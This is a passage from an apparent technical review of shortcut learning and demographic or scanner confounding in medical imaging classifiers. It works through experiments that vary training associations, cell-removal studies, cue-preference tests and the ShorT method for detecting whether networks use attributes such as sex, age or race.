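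If one group's images are harder to read, training on more of them may not close the gap in performance between groups. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether breast tissue explains the gaps between men and women in chest X-ray diagnosis. They trained networks on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using the NIH collection and CheXpert, as Larrazabal and colleagues had.

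Some patients had more than a hundred images, so the study kept only one per patient, preferably one with a disease label. For collapsed lungs in the NIH collection, the AUROC was higher for men than for women even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, it was higher for women. A difference in anatomy should affect both collections in the same direction, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

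Weng and colleagues then cropped out the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained. They also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from the NIH collection, whichever collection the classifier was trained on. This suggests that the gaps came from the NIH images or their labels rather than from what the classifiers had learned about men and women.

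Label errors are one possible explanation. Programs had extracted the diagnoses in both collections from radiologists' written reports, and they can label a report of "no change" as "no finding" even if the patient is still ill. Performance improved, especially in the NIH collection, when the researchers favored images with a disease label over randomly chosen ones. They took this as a sign that many "no finding" labels were wrong.

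Chest drains can also cause a performance gap between the sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined collapsed-lung classifiers on the same two collections and found that they did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on those with a drain but no collapsed lung. If these combinations are more common in one sex, the classifier will do worse on that sex even without using sex itself. Because drain use can differ between hospitals, the gap could also reverse from one collection to another.

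Meissen and colleagues also found gaps between men and women with balanced training data. When half the healthy training images came from each sex, the subgroup AUROC in the NIH collection was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Results in that collection were most equal when all the training images came from women. In the other two collections, they were most equal when women made up 70% and 80% of the training data.

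Skin images show a similar gap. In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) trained a melanoma classifier on images of 886 men and 858 women. The AUROC was 0.76 for men and 0.90 for women. It was 0.76 for people under 60 and 0.84 for older people, although the younger group had more training images. The researchers suggest that lesions may be harder to diagnose in some groups.

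However, a set with similar numbers of men and women can still be unbalanced if melanoma is more common in one sex. The paper doesn't report how many men and how many women had melanoma, so the classifier could have learned an association between sex and diagnosis.

The researchers also tried to remove information about sex from the network's features, using a rival predictor similar to the one in TARA. The gap shrank from 14 points to 5, mainly because the AUROC for women fell from 0.90 to 0.78, while the AUROC for men fell from 0.76 to 0.73. If the network had done poorly on men because it used their sex, removing that information should have raised their AUROC. The drop for men is only weak evidence against a shortcut, since training with the rival predictor stopped early and produced a worse classifier overall.

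### When changing the group also changes the disease

Replacing patients from one group with patients from another can also change how severe the disease is in the training data. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Each dataset had 379 people for training and validation, 34.1% of whom had Alzheimer's.

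More women in the training data tended to improve the results for both sexes. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, adding women should have helped women and harmed men. The clearest improvements came when the networks predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years, a task they had not been trained for. Three of the improvements were statistically significant, two of them for men.

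Petersen and colleagues suggest that the women's disease may have differed in severity from the men's, which could have made the women's scans more useful training examples. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, a missing-cell experiment that replaces diseased women with diseased men would make the training set less informative as well as changing the association between sex and disease. Comparing results for women and men helps to detect this, because a less informative training set should worsen results for both groups, whereas a shortcut should move the groups' alarm rates in opposite directions.

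They also trained a much simpler logistic regression model on four numbers: age, total brain volume including fluid, and the volumes of two brain regions that shrink in Alzheimer's. The share of women in the training data made no significant difference to this model, which was more accurate than the neural network on average. It had no access to other image features that might differ between the sexes. But the software that measured the brain regions relied on reference brains that may have included both sexes, so even the single-sex training sets could have contained some information about the other sex.

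### Predicting when a missing group matters

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases but not others: the group was rare in the network's earlier training, the network already did badly on it, or one diagnosis was much more common in it. None consistently predicted how much the group would benefit from more training images.

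A better predictor was how differently the network represented the groups. The researchers compared the network's internal features for two groups of patients with the same diagnosis, using the *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

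They proved a limit for networks whose features stay fixed while only the last layer changes. If the distance is at most ε for both diagnoses, then for two last layers trained on different mixtures of the groups

change in one group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the accuracy for either group can change by at most 11 points. The limit is loose, but in their experiments the distance also tended to rise with the size of the effect, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when they trained whole networks. When they added a penalty that reduced the distance by about 13%, the already small effect of the group's share fell from 0.01 to roughly zero.

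When the test was repeated with two large, general-purpose X-ray models, balancing the training data by X-ray view or procedure improved average accuracy across groups by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

For the missing-cell test, a small distance is more informative than a large one. If the features barely differ between groups, the last layer can't treat the groups very differently, which makes both a shortcut and unfamiliarity unlikely. A large distance makes both more plausible, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Training the whole network on a missing-cell set could also increase the distance, so researchers should measure it after that training too. The measurement requires diseased images from group 1, so a developer who never had any can't make it, unlike an experimenter who has held them back.

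### The full comparison is still missing

No published medical imaging study appears to have compared one type of network trained on all four kinds of set (balanced, missing-cell, mirror-image and missing-group). Larrazabal and colleagues removed whole groups, but not individual cells. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) compared a balanced set with sets in which most or all of the diseased patients were men, but included no set biased in the other direction and no single-sex set.

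The closest experiment uses ordinary photographs. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, removed each of the four cells in turn from several image collections. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, ordinary training gave these accuracies on the worst of the four test cells:

| Cell removed from training | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
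| Women with blond hair | 4.0% |
| Women without blond hair | 37.7% |
| Men with blond hair | 27.7% |
| Men without blond hair | 86.7% |

Removing men without blond hair improved the result, probably because blond men were already rare in the full collection and the network had learned to associate being male with not being blond. Removing a cell can therefore weaken a shortcut or create one, depending on which images remain.

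One training set left out blond women, and another left out non-blond women. These opposite imbalances both lowered accuracy, but we can't tell whether the errors reversed, because the paper reports the accuracy of the worst cell without identifying it. The researchers also didn't replace the removed images. Removing blond women left few blond people of either sex, which would make almost any network less likely to predict blond hair.

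### Can the training data reveal what the missing patients look like?

A network trained on a missing-cell set has to classify diseased patients from group 1 without any training examples of them. The disease might cause the same bleeding in dark and light retinas, or it might cause a different sign in dark retinas. The three remaining cells could look identical in either case, so no training method can determine from those cells alone which case is true. If a network does well on the missing patients, it is because the assumptions built into it happen to be right for them.

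Collecting more patients of the same three kinds wouldn't help. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adapting a classifier when the shares of the four cells change. The guarantee that the data determine the answer requires the probability of disease in the original population to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every possible patient. In a missing-cell set, that probability is zero for everyone in group 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

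Mahajan and colleagues show that the missing cell can be recovered under a stronger assumption, namely that the disease and the attribute make separate contributions to the logarithm of an image's probability density. Write D for diseased, H for healthy, and 0 and 1 for the groups. The two contributions then add up, and

log p(x | D, 1) = log p(x | D, 0) + log p(x | H, 1) − log p(x | H, 0) + c

All three densities on the right come from cells in the training set. The constant c doesn't depend on the image and is determined by requiring the probabilities to add up to one.

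Moving log p(x | H, 1) to the left-hand side shows that, apart from the constant, an image provides the same evidence of disease in group 1 as in group 0, so what the network learned from group 0 also applies to group 1.

The paper gives an example in which each image is just two numbers. Three cells are centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with the same spread around each. Adding the second and third centres and subtracting the first gives (−1, −1), the centre of the missing cell.

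Their method trains a network to predict the label and the attribute together, using scores that add up in this way. It then replaces the proportions in the training data with equal ones and recalculates the constants. Averaged over the four possible missing cells, worst-cell accuracy rose from 39.0% with ordinary training to 81.8% in CelebA, and from 43.0% to 78.7% in Waterbirds. When the researchers did not recalculate the constants, this accuracy reached only 58.9% in CelebA and 55.7% in Waterbirds.

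In these collections, the three remaining cells contained enough information to classify most images in the fourth, but the ordinary networks failed to use it. A similar result in a medical experiment would be evidence that a lack of diseased examples wasn't the main problem. But the assumption fails if the disease looks different in the two groups. For example, if inflammation appears red on light skin but mainly darkens dark skin, adding the separate effects of inflammation and skin tone would predict the wrong appearance for inflamed dark skin.

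*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the effects to be additive, but it needs more data. Suppose one hospital has labelled images from three cells, and a second has images from all four but knows only each patient's group, not who is diseased. The method assumes that patients in the same cell look the same at both hospitals.

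The second hospital's patients from group 1 are a mixture of healthy and diseased people, and the first hospital's data show what the healthy ones look like. If h is the share who are healthy, Bayes' theorem gives

P(diseased | x) = 1 − h × p(x | healthy) / p(x)

where both densities refer to group 1, and p(x) describes all of its patients at the second hospital. Suppose 80% of them are healthy, and a certain kind of image is twice as common among all of them as among the known healthy patients. The probability of disease for that image is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6.

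Finding h, the remaining problem, requires an *anchor set*, a kind of image that some healthy patients in group 1 have but no diseased ones do. If 10% of the known healthy patients and 8% of the unlabelled ones have such images, then h is 0.8. Without an anchor set, a small number of diseased patients who look very different from healthy ones could produce the same mixture as a larger number who look more similar.

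Ying and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, with waterbirds on water missing from the labelled data. The method was more accurate than two simpler ones in most settings, but could do worse when another cell was also very small. A difference in scanners between hospitals would be a more serious problem, because images of healthy patients at the second hospital would look different from those at the first, and the formula would count that difference as evidence of disease.

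## Varying the association from none to complete

Ordinary clinical data rarely have an empty cell. A hospital may have diseased patients from every group but far fewer from one, and a classifier that fails when a cell is empty might do well when the cell holds thirty patients. Researchers can test this by training the same network on a series of sets that gradually strengthen the association, and seeing how strong it must be before the network's errors start to follow the attribute.

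A series is also better evidence of cause than a single comparison. If the errors grow with the association and change direction when it reverses, chance is a much less likely explanation. Brown and colleagues also resample their data this way, but the photoacoustic study covers the whole range.

### Two scanners and nine strengths of association

In Bender and colleagues' study of narrowed leg arteries, the attribute is the scanner rather than a demographic group. One of the two scanners had four broken sensors out of 256, and on the other, 32 sensors registered signals slightly too early. The researchers corrected for these faults before training, but a network could still tell the scanners apart with an AUROC of 0.98 from a patch of tissue 3 millimetres wide. The disease was much harder to recognise, with an AUROC of about 0.77 from the whole image.

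Networks were trained at nine values of φ, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A positive φ means that most of the diseased patients came from scanner 1, and a negative φ means that most came from scanner 2. Every training set had 96 patients, half of them diseased and half from each scanner. At φ = 0, each combination of disease status and scanner had 24 patients. At φ = 0.25, two combinations had 30 patients and two had 18, and at φ = 0.75 they had 42 and 6.

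The study also reports results at nine test values of φ, but the researchers did not need nine groups of test patients. They used one balanced group of 64 people and changed how much each cell counted. For sensitivity, the formula is

sensitivity at φ = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on scanner 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on scanner 2

At φ = 0.5, for example, three quarters of the diseased patients should come from scanner 1, so the sensitivity measured on scanner 1 gets a weight of 0.75. For specificity the two weights swap, and a longer formula reweights the AUROC. This approach needs fewer patients, but the nine test results are not independent, because one unusual patient affects all of them.

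### Reading the grid

The full grid of 81 AUROCs is in the appendix by Bender, Knopp and colleagues, in *Supplementary*. Here are 25 of them:

| Training φ | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = 0.5 | Test φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| **−0.5** | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| **0** | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| **0.5** | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
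| **1** | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Each row of the grid shows one classifier, averaged over five networks. The classifier trained without an association performs almost equally well whichever scanner the diseased patients came from. The top row falls steadily from 1.00, when all the diseased patients come from scanner 2, to 0.00, when they all come from scanner 1, because that classifier scores everyone from scanner 2 above everyone from scanner 1.

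The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the results of ordinary testing, where the test data have the same association as the training data. The AUROC there is 0.77 without an association, 0.82 or 0.86 at a strength of 0.5, and 1.00 under full confounding. A developer choosing by these results would pick one of the two fully confounded classifiers, which are useless once the association changes.

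The difference between the two ends of a row measures how strongly a classifier depends on the scanner. It is 0.03 at φ = 0, 0.28 at −0.25, 0.29 at 0.25, 0.60 at −0.5, 0.45 at 0.5, 0.90 at −0.75 and 0.82 at 0.75. The row for −0.25 would be weak evidence by itself, because the confidence intervals at its two ends, 0.87 (0.73 to 0.96) and 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), overlap. But the row for 0.25 runs from 0.58 to 0.87, almost the reverse, and the difference keeps growing as the association gets stronger in either direction.

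The grid also shows whether the classifiers could still recognise the disease. At a test φ of −1 or 1, all the diseased patients come from one scanner and all the healthy ones from the other, so the first and last columns are the two cross-group AUROCs. The middle column is the average of those two and the two within-scanner AUROCs. For the classifier trained at −0.5, the within-scanner AUROC therefore averages

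(4 × 0.68 − 0.94 − 0.34) / 2 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 0.72 to 0.78 for eight of the nine classifiers. These eight ranked diseased patients above healthy patients from the same scanner about as well as the classifier trained on balanced data did. The association instead changed the scores of one scanner's patients relative to the other's. In the retinal experiment, by contrast, the AUROC was also lower within the group that lacked diseased training images.

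The exception is the classifier trained at −1, which had a within-scanner AUROC of 0.50. The one trained at 1 still reached 0.72, although its diagnoses followed the scanner in every case. Bender and colleagues conclude that fully confounded classifiers relied completely on the scanner. That describes their diagnoses, but the underlying scores of the classifier trained at 1 apparently still carried some information about the disease. With 64 test patients, the difference between the two AUROCs is uncertain. The reported intervals translate to roughly 0.36 to 0.66 for the classifier trained at −1 and 0.60 to 0.84 for the one trained at 1.

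### How much association is too much

The log-odds formula from the discussion of training sets predicts how quickly accuracy should fall in the two rare cells, meaning those with few training patients. Suppose that the image evidence is normally distributed and that the network always recognises the scanner. Let z be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the network's accuracy on balanced data, which is 0.74 for an accuracy of 77%. Let L be log[(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)], the amount by which the scanner alone raises or lowers the log-odds of disease. If the network makes optimal use of the scanner, its accuracy in the rare cells is the normal probability below

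z − L / (2z)

At φ = 0.5, L is 1.10, so the result is 0.74 − 1.10/1.48 ≈ 0, which corresponds to 50% accuracy. The next table compares such predictions with the photoacoustic results. The last column shows the same calculation for an easier disease that a network can diagnose with 92% accuracy.

| Strength of association | Predicted | Measured (φ negative, φ positive) | Predicted for an easier disease |
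|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 63%, 53% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41%, 50% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 28% | 19%, 28% | 76% |
| 1 | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% |

The measured figures fall about as fast as the predicted ones, with no sign that the networks ignored a weak association. But the match is rougher than it looks, because the predictions depend on how one measures the difficulty of classifying the disease. Using the AUROC of 0.77 instead of the accuracy of 77% gives predictions of 51%, 30% and 9% for the three middle rows.

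The last column shows why no single value of φ is dangerous for every classifier. An association of 0.5 lowers performance in the rare cells by 27 points if the disease is hard to see, but by only 8 if it is easy. Bender and colleagues, whose data combined an obvious scanner with a disease that was not obvious, similarly expect classifiers to tolerate a stronger association if the attribute is subtler or the diagnosis simpler.

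The column also shows that a fully confounded set reveals little about weaker associations. For the easier disease, predicted accuracy in the rare cells is 76% at φ = 0.75, 64% at 0.9, 41% at 0.98 and zero at 1. A researcher who tested only φ = 1 could easily overestimate the harm from an association of 0.75.

Pan and colleagues extend this kind of theory to any mix of the four cells, using a model with one disease feature and one attribute feature. They calculated accuracy on a balanced test for 117,649 mixes, with features that each allow 92% accuracy on their own. The mix with equal cells reached 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%, which fits their experiments with real networks.

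Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while errors become less evenly distributed across the cells. In the calculation for the harder disease, an association of 0.25 lowers average accuracy over all four cells by only about one point, from 77% to 76%. But accuracy rises to 86% in the two common cells and falls to 65% in the two rare ones.

Because the two rare cells always shrink together, a series like this never passes through a missing-cell set. To find out how many patients are enough to fill a missing cell, researchers would need a different series, such as one that keeps three cells fixed and adds diseased patients from group 1 in steps, for example 0, 10, 30, 100 and 300. If the classifier does nearly as well with 30 as with 300, a hospital could fix the problem by collecting a few dozen more images.

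### Scanner information in the features

Bender and colleagues also measured how much the networks' internal features varied with the scanner. They used the *normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (nHSIC). With X as the table of features (one row per patient), Z as the column of scanner labels, and the mean subtracted from every column of both, it is

nHSIC = ‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖ZᵀZ‖)

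Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if no feature has a linear relationship with the scanner and 1 if the scanner accounts for all the variation in the features. Replacing the scanner labels with diagnoses gives the same measure for the disease.

Before any network had processed the corrected images, the measure was 0.189 for the scanner and 0.043 for the disease. After training on balanced data, the early layers still contained much more information about the scanner than about the disease. Information about the scanner then decreased from layer to layer while information about the disease increased, until the deepest layers contained more about the disease. After training at φ = −1, information about the scanner increased towards the last layers and information about the disease fell to zero, which fits the within-scanner AUROC of 0.50.

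In the last layer before the diagnosis, the measure for the scanner rose roughly with the square of φ and exceeded the measure for the disease at every value of φ above 0.25. The scanner was easy to find in the balanced networks' features, but their errors hardly depended on it, so these networks encoded the scanner without using it much.

Maps of the most influential pixels changed in the same way. With balanced training, the networks relied mainly on the centre of the image, where the researchers expected signs of disease. As the association grew stronger, the most influential pixels shifted to areas with scanner noise, including the area above the skin.

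The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so the results may overstate how much two identical machines would differ. The type of network seems to matter less, since Bender and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a different kind of network, a transformer.

### The same experiment with sex

The test is harsh when the attribute is a scanner that the network can recognise perfectly. Knopp and colleagues, from the same research group, ran a similar series with patients' sex as the attribute. Each training set had 48 people, half of them women and half diseased. The ratio of men to women among the diseased was 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 5 to 1 or 24 to 0, giving a φ of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

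In these images, sex was about as hard to recognise as the disease, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79. The fully confounded classifier's AUROC fell by 0.21 when the researchers tested it on balanced data instead of data with the same association. In the same comparison, the AUROCs of the two fully confounded scanner classifiers fell by 0.50 and 0.39. One would expect a weaker effect from an attribute that is harder to see.

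The classifiers also tended to miss more disease in women, relative to false alarms, as the association grew. The trend was irregular between the last two steps, where the median over ten runs rose but the mean fell slightly. Knopp and colleagues attribute this to having only 40 test patients. The series had no set biased in the other direction, so it can't show whether the errors would have reversed, as they did with the scanners.

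### When two cues fit the labels equally well

Under full confounding, the disease and the attribute fit the training labels equally well. The experiment therefore tests which of these two *cues* (features that predict the label) the network comes to rely on.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for this purpose. In the original psychological test, people sort cards by a rule such as colour or shape, and have to adjust when the rule changes. In the version for neural networks, several rules fit the training data at once. For example, the training images might show only red squares with label 1, green ellipses with label 2 and blue triangles with label 3. The researchers then test the network on all nine combinations of colour and shape. If it gives a red triangle label 1, it has used colour, and if it gives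 label 3, it has used shape.

For each cue, they calculate how often the network's answer matches that cue, averaged over all combinations:

accuracy for a cue = (1 / number of combinations) × sum of P(answer matches the cue's value)

They prove that this accuracy is 100% only if the network always follows the cue. In that case, the accuracy for every other cue is exactly 1/L, where L is the number of labels. For example, a network that classifies by colour gives label 1 to all red objects, but only a third of the red objects in the test are squares, so its labels match the shape a third of the time.

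With two groups and two diagnoses, the design is the fully confounded set. In this case 1/L is 50%, which is the accuracy of any rule that uses only the attribute on a balanced test.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network, ten times each, on simple shapes that differed in colour, size, shape and orientation. All three types relied mainly on colour, scoring nearly 100% for it, and two scored no better than chance for every other feature. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mostly on size.

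They also used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. No cue dominated as colour had, and the three together did not fully explain the networks' answers, so the photographs probably contained at least one other, unlabelled cue. The researchers suspect that the networks used skin colour. Shrinking the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels may also have made age harder to detect by blurring fine details such as wrinkles.

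### Why networks rely on some cues more than others

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They draw on earlier theory about a function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. According to this theory, the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a particular function is at most about

2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. Each additional unit of complexity lowers this limit by the same factor, so far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, and training is more likely to end at a simple one.

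Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers measured how large a network had to be to memorise the labels for each cue. It took 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which the networks used the cues. The researchers also took networks that already relied on shape, size or orientation, changed their weights slightly and retrained them. The more the weights were changed, the more the retrained networks switched to colour.

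The evidence for this explanation is limited. The match rests on four cues. The researchers also estimated complexity with the same type of network whose behaviour they wanted to explain, so the result could simply mean that networks use whatever they learn most easily. They made no such estimates for the faces, so the idea that ethnicity is a simpler cue than age remains a conjecture.

An earlier experiment supports the weaker claim about ease of learning. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) made small black-and-white images with two cues, which were how a set of dots was spread out and which combination of plus signs and crosses appeared. Networks trained on the symbols alone classified them perfectly but needed about 850 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots. Networks trained on images where both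 cues predicted the label reached 96% accuracy on images with only dots and 33% on images with only symbols, which is the accuracy expected from guessing.

The researchers then made the dots misleading in 23% of the training images, and accuracy on the symbols rose from 33% to 85%. This minority of counterexamples was enough to make the networks learn a cue that they had not used at all before.

A cue can also win because it is more reliable. In Pan and colleagues' model, the two features are noisy, and the best linear classifier under full confounding combines both. Write z₁ for the disease feature and z₂ for the attribute feature, each defined from that feature's own accuracy in the same way as z above. Their theory then implies that the accuracy in the two cells without training patients is the normal probability below

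(z₁² − z₂²) / √(z₁² + z₂²)

Suppose the disease feature alone allows 92% accuracy. The classifier then gets 83% of the patients in those two cells right if the attribute feature alone allows 76% accuracy, half of them if it allows 92%, and only 3% if it allows 99.8%. The harm from full confounding therefore varies, and it is greatest when the attribute is easier to recognise than the disease, as sex is in chest X-rays.

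### Easily recognised attributes in chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues tested full confounding with several attributes. Their networks diagnosed heart failure in one hospital's patients and pneumonia in two public collections. The researchers compared these networks with others trained on sets of similar size without an association between attribute and diagnosis, and tested both on patients without one. Confounding by sex did serious damage in all three collections:

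| Images | AUROC without association | AUROC, fully confounded with sex |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital (heart failure) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC (pneumonia) | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert (pneumonia) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Sex was also one of the easiest attributes to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.96 in the hospital's images and 1.00 in the public collections. Jabbour and colleagues therefore suggest that networks are more likely to exploit an attribute that is easy to learn. For some harder attributes, including marital status and insurance type, the confounded networks clearly did better than chance, so they had also learned something about the disease.

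Confounding by pacemaker doesn't fit this pattern, because it did not lower performance even though a network could recognise pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, so this estimate is very uncertain and doesn't refute the idea. But the comparison covers only a few attributes, and they differ in more than how easy they are to recognise.

### A preference is not an inability

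A classifier that fails after fully confounded training may still be capable of learning the disease, since the demographic attribute alone was enough to predict the training labels. The networks that did not use the symbols in Wolnitza and Dellen's images learned them easily when nothing else predicted the label.

Jabbour and colleagues showed something similar in patients. They first trained a network to recognise pneumonia in data where pneumonia had no association with age. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to detect heart failure in a set where all the patients with heart failure were older and all the others were younger. The AUROC on test patients without this association was 0.84, compared with 0.66 after ordinary training on the confounded set. The heart failure labels were equally confounded in both cases, but the pretrained network had started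 with features that were useful for finding disease.

A recent experiment on collapsed lungs also changed what the network could use. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used 576 chest X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 showing neither. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, including untreated patients with a collapsed lung but no drain. The researchers trained only a last layer on top of features from an existing X-ray network.

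After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst cell was 33.3%. The same kind of layer trained on balanced data reached 56.0%. The researchers then tried to correct the confounded classifier without changing its training labels. They used 600 other X-rays, 150 from each cell, to find the direction v in which the features change when a drain is present. The simplest version of their method adds a penalty for using that direction:

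quantity to minimise = error in the diagnosis + λ(w · v)²

Here w is the list of weights in the last layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product w · v is zero when moving the features along v, the direction of a drain, has no effect on the diagnosis.

This correction closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% in worst-cell accuracy. In other versions, a language model selected the network's features that seemed to show tubes or other irrelevant details, and the researchers penalised several directions at once. Some of these versions matched or exceeded 56.0%. Since the labels still matched the presence of a drain perfectly, the features must have contained information about the collapsed lung that ordinary training had not used.

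With 25 patients in a cell, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the versions that scored higher than balanced training may not really be better. The method also had an advantage that a developer with only confounded data would lack, because the 600 extra X-rays and the patients used to choose the settings came from all four cells.

The researchers found a larger effect in bird photographs where the background always matched the bird type. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird type and background, and several versions of the correction gave 93% to 97.7%. They needed only 64 birds, each pasted onto both land and water, to find the direction for the background, and they needed no labels for bird type.

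In the X-ray experiment, confounding by drains doesn't explain all the errors, since the classifier trained on balanced data still misclassified 44% of the patients in its own worst cell.

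## Finding whether and where the model uses the attribute

A classifier's errors can suggest that it uses an attribute, but they don't show what it detects in the image. Researchers can change how strongly the classifier encodes the attribute and see whether its errors change. They can also map which parts of the image affect its output.

Measuring the encoding by itself doesn't settle the question. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained two types of network, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, to detect fluid around the lungs. In their most biased training set, almost all the X-rays with fluid came from women and almost all those without it came from men. They then weakened the association in steps, always using 10,000 X-rays, and tested how well a simple model could predict sex from each network's features:

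| Images in each rare cell | Strength of association | AUROC for sex, ResNet50 | AUROC for sex, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 (balanced) | 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Accuracy in the worst cell rose as the association weakened, but the ResNet50 features contained about as much information about sex as before. A researcher who measured 0.91 in a ResNet50 couldn't tell from that whether its training data had been balanced or heavily biased. The encoding weakened in InceptionV3 but was still substantial after balanced training.

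### ShorT: changing the encoding on purpose

Brown and colleagues developed a method called shortcut testing, or ShorT, that varies the encoding and checks whether fairness varies with it. They add a second output to the disease classifier, which predicts the patient's age from the same features. During training, each output produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust the shared layers to reduce that output's error. ShorT multiplies the age gradient by a number g before combining the two:

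adjustment to the shared layers = −(disease gradient + g × age gradient) × step size

If g is positive, the features become more useful for predicting age. If it is negative, the adjustment works in the opposite direction and removes information about age. If it is zero, the network trains as an ordinary disease classifier. The researchers used 25 values between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained five networks at each, or 125 in total. They then took three measurements:

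1. **Encoding.** They ran the usual encoding check on each network, with age as the attribute. A smaller average error, in years, means stronger encoding.
2. **Unfairness.** They fitted one curve for how sensitivity changes with age and another for how the false alarm rate changes with age, then averaged the steepness of the two. A value of 0 means no trend, and 0.01 means that performance changes by about 10.5% per decade.
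3. **The link between them.** They calculated the rank correlation (ρ) between the age error and unfairness across all the networks, leaving out those with a low AUROC for the disease.

A larger age error means that a network encodes age more weakly. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those with larger age errors should therefore be fairer, and ρ should be negative.

### Results on chest X-rays

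The main experiment used the NIH collection, with effusion, or fluid around the lungs, as the diagnosis. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The ordinary effusion classifiers fell between these limits, at 11.9 years. Changing g moved the error across most of this range.

The researchers made a biased training set by dropping many older patients without effusion and many younger patients with it. They also made a balanced set, in which patients with and without effusion had nearly the same average age.

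| Training data | Mean age with effusion | Mean age without | Unfairness of ordinary classifiers | ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.2 | 0.011 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 55.8 | 44.6 | 0.040 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.002 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

ShorT found a strong link where the researchers had created a shortcut and no significant link where they had removed the incentive for one. It also worked well in a simulation with handwritten digits, where the colour of a small square was the possible shortcut. ShorT gave a positive result in 3 of 50 tests when colour and label were only weakly associated, about as many as chance would produce, and in all 50 when the association was strong.

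The result for the original data is harder to interpret, because the networks that encoded less age information were slightly fairer but also less accurate. A classifier that has learned nothing treats all ages alike, so making a classifier worse can make it look fairer. The lower accuracy could therefore account for some of the weak correlation. This is less likely for the biased data, where removing age information roughly halved unfairness and lowered performance only slightly.

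Models that encode an attribute more strongly can also be fairer. Brown and colleagues trained networks on the original data to separate abnormal from normal X-rays, and the networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be fairer. The researchers suggest that the ordinary classifiers made too little use of age.

### Race in heart diagnoses and age in acne diagnoses

Tests with ShorT also gave evidence of a shortcut from race to cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert X-rays, where 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had the diagnosis. The researchers measured encoding by the AUROC for race. A higher AUROC means stronger encoding, so this time a shortcut should produce a positive correlation. They found ρ = 0.469 (p < 0.001).

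Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary classifier and equally accurate, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain their improvement in fairness. Age could still have contributed. Black patients in the training data were 7 to 14 years younger on average than White patients of the same sex and diagnosis, and changing how the network encoded race may also have changed how it encoded age.

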